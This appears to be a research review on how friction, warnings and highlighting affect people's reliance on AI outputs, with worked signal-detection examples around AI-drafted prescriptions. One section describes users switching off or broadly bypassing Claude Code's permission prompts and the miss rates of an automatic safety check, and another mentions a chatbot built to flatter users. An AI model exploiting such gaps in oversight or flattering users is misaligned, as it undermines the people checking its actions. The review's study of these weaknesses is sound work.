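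Highlighting makes checking easier by pointing to particular words. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) describes a field experiment on highlighting by researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's research staff had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries of company profiles from AI-generated text. A tool highlighted statements that might be untrue in orange, and text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information in purple. Below the text, it listed in blue anything from the prompt that the AI had left out. One group saw all three colours, another saw two, and a control group saw none.

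Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that the study had 140 participants and that those with all three colours found more errors and omissions but took longer. Stackpole reports that the group with two colours, who saw only the warnings about errors and omissions, also checked the text more carefully, without much delay. The researchers' own article, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* in MIT Sloan Management Review, similarly says that some friction can increase accuracy without significantly increasing task time.

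This is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing something close to their ordinary work. But Stackpole and Chakraborty describe the results only in words, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Accenture also developed the tool, and Chakraborty is the company's chief responsible AI officer. And it's debatable how much of the benefit came from friction, because an orange mark shows people where to look, which would be useful even if it slowed nobody down.

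The method also depends on what the highlighter marks. As with calibrated friction, people may assume that an unmarked sentence is safe. That would be a spillover, a change in behaviour on outputs without friction, and neither account gives figures for it.

All three groups gave similar answers when asked whether they were more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Gosline, the MIT researcher on the project, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. A simpler interpretation is that the highlighting helped people find errors in the text they were reading but taught them little about finding errors without highlighting.

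### Asking a question about the output

A prompt can also direct attention when the location of the error is unknown. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI-written plans, the lists of steps that many tools now produce before carrying out a longer request. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried through to the draft.

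Everyone first looked at the output and judged how ready it was. One group then worked out what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors.

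In Ghosh and colleagues' study, none of the groups with friction differed significantly from the control group in overreliance, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add friction. The group asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, significantly fewer than the group that imagined a step failing, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group that imagined a step failing had the highest overreliance of all, so the significant result partly reflects how badly that exercise did.

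The experiment's statistical model conflicts with its raw results in two ways. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the model links the question about assumptions to lower odds of accurate feedback than no friction (odds ratio 0.45), although raw accuracy was higher with the question. It also gives higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, where raw accuracy was lower. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate feedback, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

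Interviews with another 12 people suggest how such a question could help. Participants often reopened the source material while answering, even if they had hardly looked at it before. One participant had skimmed a draft and wasn't sure how to start checking it. While answering the question about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source document.

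Participants were poor judges of what worked. In the main experiment, they rated the combination of both exercises as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

### When the evidence itself misleads

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a reason for caution about sending people to sources to catch what an AI makes up. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions both unaided and with a language model, and judged whether each source the model cited supported its answer. Their accuracy on the questions rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model.

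When an answer came with a supporting source, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a source, compared with 92% without one. So the citations made physicians more willing to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

The comparison doesn't appear to be randomised, so the citations may not have caused all of this. A physician who already found an answer convincing might have judged its sources generously, and wrong answers with plausible sources may also be harder to spot for other reasons. Still, these physicians had assessed the sources, which most interfaces don't ask users to do, and they accepted a lot of wrong advice. A source can be out of date or support a slightly different claim from the one in the answer. A better prompt would ask whether the source covers this patient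 at this dose, because it is too easy to say yes when asked only whether the source supports the answer.

### Delay and effort on their own

The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is the best evidence here for delay, but it doesn't quite test delay alone. Participants could see the meal during the wait, before the AI's suggestion appeared. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to form their own answer in that time and then compare it with the AI's, which would make the wait an informal version of answering first. A timer on the signature button starts after the doctor has read the draft, so she can't use that time to form her own answer before seeing the AI's.

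Chen and Gero tested kinds of friction that have less to do with judging the answer. Each of their 24 participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words with six chatbot designs, with an ordinary chatbot, and without AI. One design required prompts of at least 20 words, and another asked for the person's own tentative answer before the model replied. A third blurred the reply unless the person held down four keys, and a fourth showed it for 15 seconds at a time. The fifth limited the model to one sentence per turn, and the sixth made it respond only with questions.

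All six designs increased workload, time and people's sense that the writing was theirs, compared with the ordinary chatbot. They added more time than the ordinary chatbot saved, so writing with them took longer on average than writing without AI. The chatbot that only asked questions improved people's recall of their own paragraph the most, from 0.38 to about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for people who wrote alone. Asking for a tentative answer first caused the smallest rise in frustration but didn't significantly improve recall.

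Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors. Remembering your own paragraph is different from noticing that a chatbot is wrong, so their results can't show that any of the six would make an AI tool safer. The results are more useful for showing how people get around friction. One participant padded short prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts to reach the required length. When the reply kept disappearing, some people asked the model for shorter answers they could read in time. One said they became occupied with dealing with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing their ideas.

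On this evidence, pointing people to something specific they can check quickly is the most promising feature, mainly because it helped professionals in a realistic task. Having people answer before seeing the AI's output helped with the meals but not with the physicians' cases. These studies provide no good evidence for a delay that starts after the output appears.

For a drafted prescription, this suggests showing the doctor the transcript line where she said how often to take the drug and asking her to enter the frequency from it, rather than disabling the signature button for ten seconds. None of these experiments tested that combination. Most lasted about an hour or less for each participant, so they mainly show how people respond to a friction while it is new.

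## Why do people stop noticing warnings?

A doctor may dismiss her fortieth alert of the day without reading it for any of three reasons. Her brain may respond less to the alert because she has seen it so often, which psychologists call habituation. She may have learned that alerts like this one are nearly always wrong and sensibly decided not to spend time on them. Or closing the box may have become a motor habit, so she clicks before taking in the words.

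Hospital staff tend to call all of this alert fatigue, but the remedies differ. Changing a warning's colour may help with habituation, but it doesn't help with false alarms, which a doctor can read in full and still be right to dismiss.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 prescriptions and 10 of them are wrong. A detector flags 90% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, so it flags 9 of the 10 wrong drafts and 99 of the 990 right ones. The doctor sees 108 flags, and only 9 of them (about 8%) are on wrong drafts.

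If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, and the detector flags a share *s* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, then the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the supplier improves the AI so that only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, while the detector stays the same. Over 10,000 drafts, the detector flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 999 of the 9,990 right ones. The doctor still sees about 101 flags per 1,000 drafts, nearly as many as before, but fewer than 1% of them are on wrong drafts. To bring that share back to 8%, the detector would have to flag only 1% of right drafts instead of 10%.

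Flags can be worth checking even if most are false. If a check takes two minutes, the doctor in the first case spends 24 minutes for each error she catches, compared with 200 minutes if she checked every draft. That is worthwhile if some of the errors could kill. In the second case, she spends nearly four hours per error. A doctor with a full clinic can't do that, so it is reasonable for her to start skimming the flags, even though she will eventually miss a real error.

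A high dismissal rate is therefore hard to interpret, because a doctor who examined every flag and never made a mistake would still dismiss 92% of them in the first case and 99% in the second.

### Habituation

Brain imaging provides the most direct evidence that people respond less to a repeated warning. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a security warning and fell further with later exposures.

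In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five days. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and viewed pictures of software for three seconds each. The pictures included 40 security warnings, each shown four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance changed. They appeared with a warning symbol, with a red background, jiggling or zooming in.

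Participants had to rate each warning's severity, so they had a reason to look. Even so, the average number of points their eyes fixed on fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, and activity in several brain regions also fell. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It declined more slowly for warnings that changed.

Ignoring a warning in a scanner has no consequences, so the same team also ran a field experiment. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students each downloaded and ranked three phone apps from an app store that the researchers had built but pretended not to control. Before each download, a box listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions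 and risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested any of them.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning box rejected 55%, and those whose box kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. Vance and colleagues estimated that each further box lowered the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. These small reductions added up because students saw about 70 boxes.

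The decline alone doesn't prove habituation, because the apps were all safe. A student who ignored a warning would have seen no harm come of it, and might reasonably have worried less about the next one. But changing the look of a box gives no information about the app, so the gap of 21 percentage points between the groups is good evidence that fading attention was part of the problem. The main limits are that the participants were all students and that 32 of the original 134 dropped out within the first seven days.

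### Dismissal as a motor habit

The evidence on motor habit is less direct, because few experiments separate what the hand does from what the eyes take in. Vance and colleagues review several relevant experiments. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its message, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) found that people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions.

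The experimenters attributed the second result to reduced habituation, and moving the buttons does make the box look new. But the result would also fit a partly physical habit, since a person who always clicks in the same place now has to look for the button.

People also carry habits from one warning to another. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed that people remembered how they had responded to earlier warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the risk was different. So if prescribing software shows trivial and dangerous alerts in the same style of box, doctors who get used to dismissing the trivial ones may dismiss the dangerous ones too. A bank that warns customers about every payment runs the same risk.

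### Browser warnings

People do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users of two browsers responded to more than 25 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore such warnings.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that may install malicious software | 7% | 23% |
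| Site that may steal passwords (phishing) | 9% | 18% |
| Site whose identity the browser can't confirm (SSL) | 33% | 70% |

False alarms explain part of this pattern. The list behind the first two warnings is almost never wrong. An SSL warning may mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it often means only that the site's owner set something up badly. Sunshine and colleagues had found that 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites triggered a false warning. People who click through SSL warnings may have learned how often they are wrong.

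The difference between the browsers is harder to explain. Firefox's SSL warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title, and Akhawe and Felt conclude that the user's experience of a warning can have an enormous effect on behaviour. This is probably right, but the 37-point gap overstates how much the wording and pictures matter. People chose their own browsers, so the two groups of users may have differed. Chrome also blocked some important sites completely, and the absence of those sites from its figure could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

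Another part of the gap comes from repetition. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who leaves one faulty site but visits a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's extra warnings may also have taught people to pay less attention to each one.

Requiring more clicks doesn't seem to have made much difference. Chrome's warnings about malicious software and phishing took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed them more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision and then click through whatever remains. If so, adding a second "Are you sure?" to a prescription would mostly just slow the prescriber down.

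Some of the data look like the result of fatigue, but any of the three causes could produce them. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common SSL error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through expired-certificate errors, which are rarer, 57% of the time, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds.

### Overridden drug alerts

Weingart and colleagues found that physicians overrode 91% of drug-allergy alerts and 89% of high-severity interaction alerts in a system whose alert threshold was too low. As the arithmetic above implies, physicians who read every alert carefully might have overridden just as many, so figures like these don't prove alert fatigue, though hospitals often treat them as proof.

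Somebody has to judge the overrides to tell the difference. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Experts had already removed many false alarms from the system used there. The software blocked life-threatening drug combinations. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, it showed a soft warning that prescribers could override by selecting a reason. Prescribers overrode 60% of these 24,849 warnings over three years.

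The researchers reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 32% included drug combinations that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart.

The 68% is a rough figure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, who may not be typical. The reviewers also classed certain drug pairs as inappropriate for everyone, so they may have faulted some decisions that made sense for a particular patient.

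Prescribers could still be careless when an override was appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber selected "will monitor as recommended", but the patient's records showed the monitoring in only 36% of these cases. Of the 98 overrides marked "other", which should come with a written explanation, 80 had none. Overall, prescribers overrode the warning appropriately and then did what the situation required in 214 of the 496 cases (43%). Prescribers had to select a reason from a list, which is much easier than acting on it.

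### Disclaimers under chatbot answers

ChatGPT's standing reminder to verify information has nearly every feature that makes people ignore a warning. It always looks the same, appears in the same place and requires no response. It also comes with every answer, right or wrong, so reading it doesn't help people tell which answers to check. In the formula above, it acts as a detector that flags everything, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and the share of flags that are real equals the share of answers that are wrong.

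Studies of browsers suggest that few people read passive notices. Akhawe and Felt cite an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which 16 participants were asked to browse normally and none looked at the lock icon that indicates a secure connection. They also cite an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. In Internet Explorer, 90% of those who saw a passive warning fell for the emails, compared with 45% of those who saw an interrupting warning. Nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning did. Ma and colleagues also report that warnings change behaviour substantially more when they interrupt people and require a response than when they stay in the background.

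None of these studies tested a disclaimer under an AI answer. The closest evidence is from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 participants used AI agents for tasks in areas such as recruitment, software and healthcare. An abstract warning that appeared once failed almost completely. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent, because participants took them as a sign of transparency. A disclaimer could therefore make some users less careful, although it can still inform people new to chatbots.

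### Permission prompts in AI agents

An AI agent that acts on a computer can ask for approval before each step. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A later Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and calls the result "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

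These rates have the same problem as override rates, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything. But a plan leaves far more room for disagreement than a single command, and a user might reject one because it is badly thought out rather than dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and tested their attention by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

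The drop from 17% to 5% is large, but fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation, because more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Many may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or may not have recognised the danger. Some may not have cared, because none of their own files were at stake in the test environment. In a laboratory study of browser warnings by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

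Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Writing such a rule is a deliberate choice, so habituation and motor habit can't directly explain it. These users had decided the prompts weren't worth the interruption.

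People who stop reading every prompt may still supervise the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. That could be a better use of attention than reading them all, as long as the user can step in before the agent does something irreversible.

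### What slows the decline

Showing fewer alerts is the obvious remedy, and moderate evidence supports it. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014), cited by Vance and colleagues, showing a dialog box more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. The Harvard-affiliated practices also had a much lower override rate (60%) than the system with the low threshold, where rates were around 90%, but the two systems differed in other ways. Akhawe and Felt recommend that, before introducing a new warning, designers estimate how often it will appear.

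Better targeting reduces false alarms but usually misses more real errors. In Anthropic's figures for its automatic check, a fast first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only 52 dangerous actions.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the first filter alone would raise about 8,600 alarms, about 93 of them real. Adding the second stage would cut that to about 480 alarms, 83 of them real. If a person had to review the alarms, the two-stage version would probably catch more dangerous actions, because hardly anyone would read 8,600 alarms carefully to find 93 real ones. But Anthropic's system usually sends the agent back to look for a safer route instead of asking a person, so its figures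 don't show whether this is true.

Varying a warning's appearance has the best experimental support, because the field experiment with students randomly assigned the designs, measured real choices and lasted three weeks. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) also report, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, that varied warnings held more attention than unchanging ones throughout a five-day experiment. But even the students who saw changing warnings became less careful, and nobody in these studies used the warnings for months, as a doctor would. In professional software, moving a button to break a habit could also cause a new slip.

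People can reasonably decide to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms. Making warnings easier to check addresses this in a way that new colours can't. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupted people and were easy to verify. When checking was too demanding, an interruption made people aware that something might be wrong, but they resorted to guessing. Each participant took part only once, so the study can't show whether easy checks keep people attentive over time.

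The warning itself has to contain the information users need, because few of them open a link to read more. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and none of the recorded Firefox users opened "Technical Details". Chrome named the specific error in the main text, and its click-through rates differed by 24 percentage points between types of error. Firefox left the error out of its main warning, and the type of error had little effect on how its users responded.

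In the earlier example where one draft in 1,000 was wrong, the doctor spent nearly four hours checking for each error she caught. If the flag showed the dose in the draft beside the transcript line where she stated it, a check might take ten seconds instead of two minutes. She would then spend about 19 minutes per error, less than she spent on each when the AI made ten times as many mistakes.

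## When does friction make people distrust correct answers?

A warning that people notice can still fail if it makes them suspicious of everything the AI produces. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 AI-drafted prescriptions, 20 of which are wrong. Without friction, she accepts 12 of the wrong drafts and 76 of the 80 right ones. Her hospital then tries two kinds of friction: a side-by-side check that makes her compare each draft with what she said in the consultation, and a red banner warning that AI drafts often contain serious errors.

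| | No friction | Side-by-side check | Red banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Right drafts accepted (of 80) | 76 | 75 | 50 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 89 | 64 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.39 | 2.06 | 0.84 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.95 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

Both frictions halve overreliance, so they would look equally effective in a study that counted only accepted errors. But the side-by-side check makes her reject one correct draft, while the banner makes her reject 26. She makes fewer correct decisions with the banner than with no friction, so her judgement has not improved. The banner may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

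The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Sensitivity measures how well the doctor distinguishes right drafts from wrong ones. The criterion measures how much convincing she needs before she accepts a draft. If *H* is the share of right outputs that a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then:

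*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Without friction, the doctor accepts 95% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. A negative criterion means she leans towards accepting drafts, and a positive one towards rejecting them.

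The banner made the doctor worse at telling right drafts from wrong ones, as well as stricter. If she had only become stricter, just enough to accept only six wrong drafts, she would still have accepted about 65 right ones. She accepted only 50, perhaps because she started rejecting drafts for irrelevant reasons, such as an unfamiliar brand name.

Accuracy figures can hide a change in the criterion, because an increase in one kind of error can cancel out a decrease in the other. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI tools often miss such changes. It also reports that expertise doesn't protect people from an interface that shifts their criterion.

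### How often people reject correct advice

Added suspicion is a concern because people in many experiments already reject much of the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, and the others included spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time. People adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it correctly disagreed with their initial judgement, and they kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

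In 100 typical cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. People rejected about 14 of the 21 correct answers and switched to about three of the 13 wrong ones. In roughly ten more cases, the person and the AI started with the same wrong answer, so there was no disagreement to alert anyone.

By the formulas above, these averages give a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to reject both. Berger and colleagues' model implies that this tendency does more harm when the AI is more accurate than the person. In one dataset, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87%, so simply accepting more of its advice would have helped them.

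The 34% figure pools laypeople with clinicians, so it doesn't show how often doctors reject good advice. The 2026 study of 46 physicians and cited sources gives more direct evidence. Without a supporting source, those physicians also adopted correct advice only 34% of the time. By the same formulas, their sensitivity was about 1.0 and their criterion was a strict 0.9. With a supporting source, their sensitivity was only about 0.35 and their criterion was −0.6. The sources may therefore have made physicians more trusting and less able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

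One way to avoid the problem is to stop asking people to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI decide independently, and that a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, settles any disagreement. In simulations with the existing data, this beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong.

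However, the tiebreaker rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people who received advice in the usual way. The method is therefore a poor fit where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Three frictions on the same questions

An experiment can show whether friction helps people tell right advice from wrong only if it includes both kinds and reports the results for each separately. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports such an experiment with 400 online participants. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for about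 half of the logic advice to be wrong.

One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the full context. A third saw advice with highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two rows come from applying the formulas above to the published rates.

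| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people more suspicious. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. The highlighting showed where the model's word choice was uncertain, not where its reasoning was wrong, so it may have raised doubts without helping people resolve them.

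The disclaimer did best, which is surprising given how easily people ignore standing notices. It was the only friction that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, but it did so only on the two logic questions, not on the bean estimates. Each participant also saw it at most four times, so they had little chance to get used to it, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last. Relying on this result to design a product that people use every day would be unwise.

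The bean estimates give a clearer example of suspicion without better judgement. In the implied-answer version, the advice stopped before the final calculation. The share of people who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Sensitivity barely changed (0.30 and 0.26). Bo and colleagues suggest that people may have felt finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort. If so, "suspicion" isn't quite the right word, but people still lost the benefit of the good advice.

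### Spillover to outputs without friction

The frictions in that experiment applied to every answer in a group. Collins and colleagues tested selective friction, which should do less harm because it leaves reliable outputs alone, and found that people's behaviour changed on those outputs too.

The researchers recruited 100 people to answer 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high school computer science and high school biology. The first 20 questions, five on each topic, were a quiz to estimate each person's ability. On the other 40, participants could press a button to see a language model's answer, and they learned after each question whether they were right.

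For 47 people, the button showed the model's prediction immediately. The other 53 faced friction on any topic where their quiz score was higher than the model's expected score. (The paper's printed formula reverses this inequality, but its text and results match this rule.) They saw both scores out of ten for that topic and had to click a second button to confirm that they really wanted to see the prediction.

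| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 30% | about 30% | 60% | about 90% |
| People who met the friction (of 53) | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Participants' accuracy, no-friction group | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Participants' accuracy, friction group | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |

People in the friction group asked for the model's answer significantly less often in all four topics, including biology, where none of them encountered friction. Asking less made sense in mathematics, because the model was usually wrong. In biology the model was right about 90% of the time, so someone who always copied its answers would have scored far better than the participants did.

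Accuracy didn't change significantly in any topic, but the experiment was small enough to miss a real drop. In biology, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so a ten-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed. People may also have mainly skipped requests they didn't need. Some participants said they had clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had.

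Collins and colleagues offer two explanations for the spillover. People who read that the model was bad at mathematics may have assumed that it was also bad at biology, or the comparison may have made them more confident in themselves. The average ratings are consistent with both explanations. In biology, people in the friction group expected the model to get 55% of questions right, compared with 60% in the other group, and rated their own ability at 48%, compared with 40%. These differences are small relative to their standard errors.

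A third possibility is that people stopped pressing the button to avoid another annoying pop-up. The experiment can't rule this out, because the extra click and the message about scores always came together. Whatever the cause, the habit would be hard to correct, since participants learned whether the model was right only when they looked at its answer. Those who stopped asking it about biology also stopped seeing evidence that it was good at biology.

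### General and specific warnings about news

Studies of false news have used larger samples and compared different wordings. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021) showed people six false and three true headlines and asked them to rate the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Some people first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one from Facebook. Some saw tags on four of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers had disputed them or rated them false.

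The general warning lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points and belief in true ones by 0.12, so it made people slightly more suspicious without helping them tell the two apart. This is a "tainted truth" effect, a term in the subtitle of Freeze, Baumgartner and colleagues' *Fake Claims of Fake News* (2021). By contrast, the "Disputed" tag lowered belief in the tagged headlines by 0.24 points and the "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34, and neither measurably changed belief in true headlines.

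The specific tags may have undone the harm from the general warning. Among people who saw both the warning and "Rated false" tags, belief in true headlines was about 0.05 points higher than among people who saw neither. Tags may give people specific headlines to distrust.

Specific tags also make everything without a tag look safer. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested 5,271 people and tagged half of the false headlines as disputed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating fell from 0.220 to 0.187 for tagged headlines, but rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect, but their estimates were in the same direction and their experiment couldn't have detected an effect this small.

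In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues put a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without stamps, people would consider sharing 30% of the false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16% of the stamped headlines and 36% of the unstamped false ones.

Stamping was still worthwhile overall, because it covered most of the false headlines and cut how often people shared them from 30% to about 21%. But sharing would have gone up if the stamps had covered less than about a third of the false headlines and both effects had stayed the same size. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the implied truth effect might well shrink if people knew that the checkers missed so much.

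Trusting unflagged items more can be reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues show that someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule will do this if a missing tag might mean that a headline has passed a check. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 10 of them wrong, the detector left 892 unflagged, and only one of those was wrong. The doctor is right to trust them more than the average draft. But she may overestimate what the detector covers. If it checks only the dose, an unflagged prescription can still have "daily" where it should have "weekly".

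### Labels on AI content

A label that says only that an AI produced something works more like a general warning than a specific tag. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that such labels made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. The paper raises the concern that labels could lower trust in accurate AI text while raising trust in inaccurate text that has no label. In a tool where an AI writes every output, the label can't help users tell right outputs from wrong ones, because both carry it.

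Labels can also change what people say about an AI more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people saw one of three banners, or none, above a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain AI label had no significant effect on how they saw the chatbot. Banners that warned of the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and Li and colleagues found the same with security warnings. Surveying users' trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting which right and wrong outputs they accept.

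### Wording and targeting that limit spillover

The best-supported way to keep people trusting correct outputs is to attach the warning to a particular output and say what is wrong with it. In Clayton and colleagues' study, a more strongly worded warning reduced belief in false headlines more than "Disputed" did, without measurably reducing belief in true ones. For a drafted prescription, "this dose differs from the one you dictated" should reduce trust in correct drafts less than "AI drafts may contain errors" would. This is an inference from news headlines, and doctors reading prescriptions may respond differently.

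Marking outputs that have passed a check can also prevent the implied truth effect. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" stamps to three-quarters of the true headlines, people no longer favoured unstamped headlines and were slightly less willing to share them than people who saw no stamps. This caution is sensible if a missing stamp means a headline is unchecked, but some of the unstamped headlines were true, so people were again a little suspicious of correct items.

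Prescribing software could copy this by showing whether the dose matches the transcript, differs from it, or hasn't been checked. Naming the dose matters because a general "verified" mark could lead a doctor to assume the software had also checked the frequency and the choice of drug. Even an accurate mark could increase overreliance, as the cited sources may have done with the 46 physicians. None of these experiments tested such marks on AI drafts in professional work.

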